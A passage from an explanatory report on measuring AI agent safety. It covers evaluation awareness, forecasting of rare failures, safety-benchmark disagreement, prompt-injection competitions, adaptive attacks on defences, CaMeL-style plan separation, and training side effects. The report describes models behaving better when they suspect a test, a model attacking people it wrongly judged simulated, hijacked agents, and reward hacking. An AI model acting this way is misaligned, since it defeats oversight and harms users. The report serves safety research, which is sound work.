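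Neither figure measures how much worse the model would behave in real use. cheema (2026) makes this complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, writing that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. In the worst case, an agent would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of 30,000 clean runs, only about 1,200 runs would carry any information about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. An agent that recognised every test could pass any number of runs and still be unsafe in use.

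In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks.

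An agent can also behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An agent that makes this mistake in deployment could do harm because it believes its actions have no real consequences. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

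Testers can make their tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, but they can't be sure that either method works in every case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Test results contain more information than the number of failures. A model that rejects two forged invoices may have been a thousand times more likely to accept the first than the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in likelihood to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

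For each query in a test set, they estimate the chance that the model will respond in the unwanted way, either by asking many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then take the ten riskiest queries and fit a trend to them. If p is the risk of the worst query among n, the trend has the form

−log p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the test. Suppose the most persuasive of 100 forgeries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10^−4), and the most persuasive of 1,000 succeeds once in 100 (10^−2). Ten times as many forgeries have halved the exponent, from 4 to 2. The method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 forgeries would then succeed one time in ten, and the worst of 100,000 almost one time in three.

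Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

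A developer can use a forecast that is accurate within a factor of ten to see that a problem is coming, but it is too rough to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000. The experiments checked forecasts at no more than a thousand times the size of the test, while a widely used model handles billions of queries. They also involved answers to single questions, whereas an agent's failure may depend on forty earlier steps. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries resembled those in use and that attackers didn't adapt to the model, so their method doesn't solve the problems that arise when either assumption is false. It also doesn't correct for a model that recognises the test.

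### Release in stages and evidence from use

Gradual release lets a firm collect evidence from real work while limiting the damage. After n clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the firm should expect at most three failures on average in the next n runs. If it went straight from 300 clean tests to 30,000 live payments, the same bound would allow an average of up to 300 failures. The firm could start by letting the agent pay small invoices on its own, require an employee to approve the rest, and raise the limit as clean payments accumulate.

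This works best when failures are visible and the firm can tolerate a few of them. A fraudster may wait until the limit is high enough to make the fraud worthwhile. Early users also bear risks for the benefit of later ones, an ethical question Strigini raises about self-driving cars.

Developers can restrict who gets a model as well as how widely they release it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, while the general public gets the same model with stricter safeguards. Vetting reduces the danger but makes the evidence less representative, since developers can infer little from a clean record among vetted users about what a criminal would do with the model.

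Pan and colleagues propose that developers keep collecting evidence after release, as engineers do for other machines. They would define what counts as a failure and the conditions in which the agent is supposed to work, then monitor it in use and retest affected parts after every change. They would track failures and repairs over time to see whether the agent was becoming more reliable.

Their analysis of self-driving tests in California shows how such evidence can mislead. They divided the number of times that cars left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019 by the miles driven. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, too large to distinguish the improvement from no change. Cruise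 and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction.

The number of miles driven matters as much as the correction, because a company that drives more will usually record more events. For an agent, the equivalent of mileage could be tasks, hours of work or uses of a tool. A firm that logs its agent's bad payments but not how many invoices the agent handled can't calculate a failure rate.

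## What safety benchmarks measure and where they disagree

Researchers publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone choosing between agents can compare them on the same tests. If safety were a single quantity, most safety benchmarks would rank models in roughly the same order.

### How a benchmark works

An agent safety benchmark combines a simulated environment, a set of tasks, a source of danger and a scoring rule. AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, simulates settings such as a bank and a travel service. The agent gets an ordinary task, and something it reads contains a planted instruction, perhaps to send money to an attacker. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task.

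Other benchmarks change the source of danger or the scoring. In AgentHarm, the danger comes from the user, who asks for help with fraud or another crime, and a language model grades the result against human-written criteria. In ODCV-Bench, the danger comes from a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking a rule, not from an attacker. Language models judge how serious any violation is.

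A good score can be misleading. On AgentHarm, an agent that attempts a fraud and achieves nothing scores as well as one that refuses. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each is unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

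### Forty benchmarks and their gaps

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026 and recorded which of ten risks each one mainly tests. Some benchmarks count towards more than one risk.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | The agent carries out a user's harmful request | 4 |
| Prompt injection | The agent follows instructions hidden in what it reads | 5 |
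| Tool misuse | The agent has a harmless goal but uses a tool wrongly | 5 |
| Misaligned goals | The agent breaks an unstated limit to reach a target | 4 |
| Groups of agents | Agents collude, or pass on errors and secrets | 9 |
| Memory | Corrupted or lost records change later behaviour | 7 |
| Environment | The agent damages its surroundings, mostly simulated homes | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | The agent evades or resists human control | 6 |
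| Privacy | The agent exposes sensitive data | 6 |
| Robustness and reliability | The agent behaves inconsistently or acts on invented facts | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none makes it the main subject. A high count can also hide a gap. The six benchmarks devoted to memory all test attacks, and none checks whether a routine summary drops a safety instruction. None of the ten risks is chiefly about accountability. (One author assigned the categories and three language models then looked for errors, so other researchers might count some borderline cases differently.)

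Li and colleagues also classified the benchmarks by method, along six axes. The table gives the number of benchmarks with each answer.

| Question | Commonest answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the danger come from? | Material the agent reads (13) | Other agents (9), incentives in the task (8), the agent's own tendencies (6), the user (4) |
| How realistic is the environment? | An isolated simulation (34) | Real tools in a sealed container (4), live systems (1), a language model imitating the tools (1) |
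| What can the agent do? | Use a fixed set of tools (26) | Use open-ended tools (7), plan with lasting memory (6), produce text only (1) |
| How does scoring work? | Fixed rules (28) | A language model (7), a mixture (4), human-written criteria (1) |
| What counts as a failure? | One forbidden action (16) | A pattern across cases (11), a harmful outcome (10), an underlying tendency (3) |
| Does usefulness count? | No (24) | As a separate score (12), in a joint score (3), as a test for excessive refusal (1) |

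Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 don't measure usefulness, so an agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe on them. Only two give more weight to more severe failures, so most count a needless notification the same as a €10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

Li and colleagues argue that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, found unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of its risky tasks even when the requests were harmless. ToolEmu, which imitates tools, found failures 23.9% of the time. The two benchmarks also used different tasks and models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

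### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree by running twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent (another test of prompt injection) and taking ODCV-Bench scores from that benchmark's published results. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank.

Suppose a firm ranks four agents on three tests, with 1 as the safest.

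| | Forgeries | Harmful requests | Privacy | Sum of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Agent B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Agent D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

If the three tests agreed perfectly, the sums would be 3, 6, 9 and 12. Here they bunch around their average of 7.5. The squared distances from 7.5 add up to S = 5, compared with 45 for perfect agreement, so W = 5/45, or 0.11. For m rankings of n agents, the formula is

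W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

The forgery and harmful-request rankings are similar, and the privacy ranking comes close to reversing both. W is low even though these tests are related, because it reflects the average agreement between pairs of tests, and strong positive and negative relationships can cancel out.

The next table shows seven of the twelve models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means less safe.

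| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no score | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

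Li and colleagues found no evidence of agreement among the rankings (W = 0.10, p = 0.94), since unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. They described the result as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety.

The data don't fully support that interpretation. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score, so W covers eleven models. Ten of them tie at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark adds almost nothing to the ranking. The published scores, rounded to two decimals, give a W of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so neither value shows agreement. But with four rankings of eleven models, W must exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28 between benchmarks, and a comparison this small would usually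 miss weaker agreement.

Models that did worse on AgentDojo tended to do better on ODCV-Bench (rank correlation −0.53, p = 0.016), so the kinds of safety these two benchmarks measure may be inversely related. However, the correlation is not significant after Li and colleagues correct for comparing six pairs of benchmarks.

The AgentDojo scores are also puzzling because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the worst possible score on AgentDojo and the best possible on InjecAgent, though both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues argue that capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones, and note that the models rank similarly in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. A mistake that reversed the scores would produce the same similarity. If the AgentDojo ranking were reversed, W would rise to about 0.56 after correcting for ties (p ≈ 0.01), and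 the study would have found agreement. Li and colleagues report no such mistake, but their result depends so much on one benchmark that it needs replication.

Wang and colleagues ran a partial replication with 18 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm rank those models differently. Random variation between test items is unlikely to explain the differences, because when they split each benchmark in half, each model scored almost the same on both halves.

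A small sample of models can easily suggest a trade-off between benchmarks that disappears in a larger one. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

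### Reliability beside capability

Rabanser and colleagues address part of the gap in robustness testing by measuring how dependably agents perform on two existing benchmarks of ability. GAIA has 165 research tasks involving web pages and files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They ran agents based on 15 models through each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

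The twelve metrics below all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Metric | Range across 15 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Copes with failing tools | 0.81–1.00 |
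| | Copes with changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Copes with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Average confidence matches success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | More confident when right than when wrong | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Both combined (Brier score) | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Follows rules, such as checking identity | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Violations are mild | 0.39–0.88 |

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be separate from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1, the maximum. This is why the least accurate agent, which completes 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other agents.

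The main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability. The least accurate agent has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the most accurate, which completes 80% of tasks, has 0.85. The overall figure excludes safety because an average could hide rare disasters. Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench, but on GAIA the agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

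The gap looks smaller when measured by how much remains to be fixed. Between those two agents, the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about half and the share of failed tasks by about three quarters. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. They don't expect perfect reliability in three years, as a straight-line projection would suggest, because they think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

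Two benchmarks, each run with one harness, are a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole industry, and the safety scores rely on GPT-4o, an older model, as the judge. The tracker also lists repairs to the tests: in earlier runs, an agent could find GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on public websites. The newest models in the tracker date from mid-2026, so it has no figures for Claude Fable 5.2 or its contemporaries.

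### One general factor or several

If most safety scores simply follow capability, a developer could make agents safer on every dimension by making them more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely safety scores follow capability in chat models. It combined scores from a dozen ability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the differences between 26 models, and then correlated that score with scores on safety benchmarks.

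Scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues warn that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. However, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding flattery (−0.67) and at behaving ethically in text-based games (−0.50). They suggest that tests of knowledge may correlate with capability while tests of conduct may not, but they advise measuring each benchmark's correlation instead of relying on this distinction.

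Wang and colleagues' results for agents partly fit that pattern. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to be better at telling safe records from unsafe ones on R-Judge (correlation 0.71). But models that knew more by a broader measure tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). With 40 models instead of 21, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, and it is unclear from the data whether that change is real.

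Models' scores on different safety benchmarks seem to be less closely related than their scores on different ability benchmarks. Factor analysis finds how few underlying quantities could account for a set of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores on ten ability benchmarks across 156 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in scores on eight safety benchmarks for chat models, and three factors explained 77%, across 134 models.

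The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77 in absolute value. These results are good evidence that chat safety has more than one dimension, but none of the eight benchmarks tests an agent's actions.

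Results from single benchmarks conflict. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, while *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejected a one-factor account of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Even a clear answer would cover only refusals, not privacy or reliability.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model had better general knowledge (−0.47), but the relationship disappeared (−0.03) after the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages. This shows that language ability alone doesn't explain the safety differences. The result is weak evidence on whether more capable models are safer overall, because the adjustment removes the average differences between models.

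More accurate agents tend to be more reliable overall, but not equally so on every measure. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88, although the gains in reliability are small. Accuracy correlates at about 0.85 with how well an agent's confidence matches its results and 0.84 with following rules, but at 0.57 with consistent outcomes and only 0.16 with coping with reworded instructions. A firm that looked only at accuracy would therefore learn little about how an agent handles a rephrased request.

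### Data that would decide

To distinguish between the two hypotheses for agents, researchers would need to run the same large set of models on all seven dimensions, with at least two tests per dimension that use different methods. If the dimensions are distinct, two tests of privacy should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of misuse. If capability explains most of the scores, the correlations between dimensions should largely vanish among equally capable models. The measure of capability should include agent tasks as well as exam questions.

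Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 models, but Wang and colleagues could compare only 18 on three benchmarks. The number of developers matters too, because models from the same company share training methods and data. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores but different developers could differ widely in safety. Researchers would also have to account for evaluation awareness, which could raise a model's scores on every benchmark and make it look as if a general safety factor exists.

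Even complete data of this kind would only compare different models. If stricter models leak less private information, the cause could be their strictness or something else their developers do. To find out whether the dimensions interact, researchers have to change a single agent and measure it before and after the change.

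## Experiments on hidden instructions and the cost of defences

A tester can measure the effect of a defence against prompt injection by running the same agent on the same hidden instruction with and without the defence. More than two thousand people have also competed for prize money by attacking agents with hidden instructions. Prompt injection is therefore probably the best-measured unsolved problem in agent safety.

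### One stream of text

A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around an email to show that it came from outside, and train the model to ignore instructions between those markers. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the text between them as data.

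In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type a command too. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text apart, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider can trick it into misusing its special privileges. They can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

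### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They made about 1.8 million attempts. Over 62,000 of these got an agent to break its rules, and every model was successfully attacked at least once.

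Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so hiding the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. One attempt per setting succeeded in 20% to 60% of settings, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Attacks that beat a robust model usually beat weaker ones too, so if a firm uses one model to check another's work, the same attack may defeat both.

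In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later competition with a harder goal. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

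The 27.1% rate counts sessions, which can include many attempts, while the later single-figure rate counts individual attempts, so the drop between them doesn't show progress. In the later competition, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging, a fourfold difference due only to the choice of denominator.

Neither competition shows how often real attacks succeed. In the later one, participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, information a fraudster rarely has. But participants couldn't adjust an attack partway through in response to what the agent did, as a fraudster could over several emails.

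### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and look for a way around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) looked for ways around 12 published defences, using automated search, attackers trained by trial and error, and a competition with over 500 people. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

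| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra wording in the prompt | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | Over 95% for all three defences |
| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% for one defence, 100% for two |
| Separate detector | Scans text and blocks anything suspicious | Over 90% for three defences, 71% for one |
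| Secret check | Runs a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb | 100% for one defence, 76–95% for the other |

Meta SecAlign, one of the defences in the second row, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time. In the last row, the lower figure is for an attacker who didn't know about the defence, and the higher figure is for one who did.

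People were still better attackers than software. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A developer whose automated tests find no weakness can't conclude that there is none.

These tests gave the attacker advantages, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, a confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks. They also used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. All twelve defences depend on a model or detector responding correctly to hostile text, so the results don't apply to defences that limit what an agent can do after it has been fooled.

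### Newer models on fixed and adaptive tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published results of both kinds for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. For the fixed test, the security company Gray Swan, which had run the two public competitions, used 1,804 attacks collected from its contests. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, down from 6.5% against Fable 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

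In the adaptive test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran the test with and without its probes, which inspect the material a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table shows the results for models that reason before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
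| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

On the fixed test, attacks succeeded less than a sixth as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, but on the adaptive test Fable 5.1 hardly improved. The fixed results alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking Anthropic had almost solved the problem. Sonnet 5 did far better than either Fable model on the adaptive test, so models of the same general kind can differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks.

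The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would breach about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker breached only 18, so a firm needs to know whether its own work resembles the vulnerable scenarios. Even where all 200 attempts failed, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three.

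An attacker trained on the newest models might do better than this one. But Anthropic points out that criminals usually can't practise on the exact system they plan to attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

The success of attacks also depends on the agent's task and how the attack reaches it. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that none of 200 attempts against a coding agent succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

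### Separating the plan from the data

Engineers can instead assume that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and limit the damage. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and explains how it works.

Suppose the firm's invoice agent uses CaMeL and an employee types "pay this week's invoices". The planning model receives this request but never receives an invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program opens the folder, gets the supplier, amount and account number from each invoice, and pays the invoice if it finds a matching order.

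The interpreter runs this program. To get an account number, it gives the invoice to a second model, which can return a value but can't use any tools. The interpreter stores the value with a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each payment, a policy (a rule written in code) checks the labels and the proposed payment, then allows or denies it.

An instruction hidden in white text on a forged invoice can reach the second model, but it can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads it. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack, so wording the instruction more cleverly doesn't help an attacker get around it.

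The white text could still make the second model return the fraudster's account number, and the plan would then send the correct type of payment to the wrong account. The labels are meant to prevent this. The interpreter blocks the transfer if the policy allows payments only to accounts in the firm's own supplier register, but it sends the money to the fraudster if the policy accepts any account number printed on an invoice.

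The labels can also protect privacy, for example by keeping a colleague's sick note out of a query to an outside contractor.

CaMeL leaves several problems open. The plan may depend on an answer from the second model, such as whether an email confirms an order, and a false email can change that answer without containing any instruction. CaMeL also trusts an employee's request, even if the employee asks the agent to pay a company that doesn't exist. The policies can contain mistakes too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to check a plan before it runs, which weakens the guarantees about where information can go.

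### What security costs in usefulness

The planning model has to write its program before the documents are read. This works for paying invoices, where the steps are nearly always the same, but it works badly for a request like "do whatever the accountant's email asks", because the steps are in the email. The system can only do that task by letting the email determine the plan, which removes the protection.

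Policies also block some honest actions. A supplier that really has changed banks will send an account number that isn't in the register. Suppose this or another unexpected change affects 3% of the firm's 2,000 invoices a year. An employee would have to check 60 invoices, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each. Stopping most payment fraud is well worth that time. An assistant that handles all of a manager's email would run into exceptions far more often, so the manager might switch the protection off.

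A protected agent's completion rate on a benchmark is only a rough guide for a particular firm, because the drop in completed tasks depends on how many of the firm's tasks have steps that nobody can specify in advance. For a fair comparison, the firm would run its own tasks with and without the defence and count both failed attacks and unfinished tasks.

Detectors have a drawback too, because they raise false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless documents. It would raise about 110 false alarms for every attack it caught, and making it more sensitive would raise more. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked so ordinary that a detector could catch them only by flagging many more harmless documents.

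David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model handles material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. After opening a supplier's bill, the invoice agent could then only request payment, as the supplier can. The rule is easy to understand and prevents most of the fraud, but somebody else would have to make the payment, which is the job the firm bought the agent to do.

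Later work tries to reduce these losses. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events, so that a checker can examine a plan before it runs. It also addresses liveness, the requirement that something useful eventually happens. A system that denied every action would never pay a forged invoice, but it would fail this requirement. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points to older research languages whose compilers check the flow of information before a program starts. Checking before a run could keep an agent from starting jobs that a policy would stop halfway, but it can't supply steps that depend on documents the agent hasn't read yet.

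A more secure model isn't always less useful. Anthropic gave its coding agents 61 legitimate security requests, ten times each. Sonnet 5, the hardest of its models to hijack in the adaptive test, helped with the fewest (96.9%), but Opus 5 helped with the most (99.7%) and was still much harder to hijack than either Fable model. These results cover too few models and only one kind of request to establish a general pattern.

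Safeguards against misuse can make an agent less useful without better protecting it from hidden instructions. In Gray Swan's fixed test, filters that look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to Opus 4.8, an older model. Across all types of task, hidden instructions succeeded about equally often in the runs sent to the older model (1 of 1,653) and those that weren't (4 of 5,471). The filters may redirect a smaller share of runs in everyday work, because the planted attacks could have triggered them in the test.

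### Youth or design

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. In a demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

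David C and OpenAI agree about the outlook but differ in emphasis. OpenAI relies heavily on finding new attacks before criminals do and training its agent to resist them, with further safeguards around the model. It wants people eventually to trust the agent as they would a careful colleague. David C puts more weight on fixed rules outside the model, and advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job. The adaptive tests support David C's emphasis for high-value actions such as payments, because training has so far lowered attacks' success rate without bringing it to zero. OpenAI's approach may be more practical for an agent that browses the open web, where nobody can write rules for every page.

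The falling attack success rates on fixed tests fit the explanation that the gap exists because the field is young. The large difference between Sonnet 5 and the Fable models also suggests that developers could improve their models considerably without a new design. But fixed tests exaggerate the progress, and Nasr and colleagues regard prompt injection as a form of a problem that researchers have studied for more than a decade in image recognition, where small changes to a picture can make a model misidentify it. Image recognition researchers still regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

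The history of database attacks supports a third explanation, that people leave known methods unused. According to David C, those attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases that their owners had done little to protect. Default settings improved after a decade of break-ins. Firms could make the same mistake with agents by giving them access to payments and private files without the limits engineers already know how to build.

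Each of the three explanations applies to a different part of the problem. More experience should make agents harder to fool, and wider use of existing designs should reduce the damage when someone does fool them. Current language models work in a way that leaves no boundary between instructions and data, so that part of the problem will remain until somebody builds a model that enforces one.

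## Experiments on how training one behaviour alters others

Developers change what a model does mostly by training it further. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn its input into output, and the same weights produce all of its behaviour. If a firm trains its invoice agent to distrust unfamiliar suppliers, the agent may also become less honest with familiar ones. Researchers can check for such side effects by comparing the agent with and without the extra training on tasks that the training didn't cover.

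Some researchers deliberately train a model to behave badly in one way to find out how its other behaviour changes. These experiments can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is in products. Comparisons of released models provide evidence about products, but it is harder to identify what caused a difference between the models.

### Bad habits that spread

OpenAI cites a growing body of research in which training models on narrow misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, led to broader misalignment.

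Reward hacking can spread too. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) showed that models trained in simpler settings could go on to hack their own reward system, interfering with their score instead of earning it. Anthropic presents this as a controlled demonstration of what can happen in principle.

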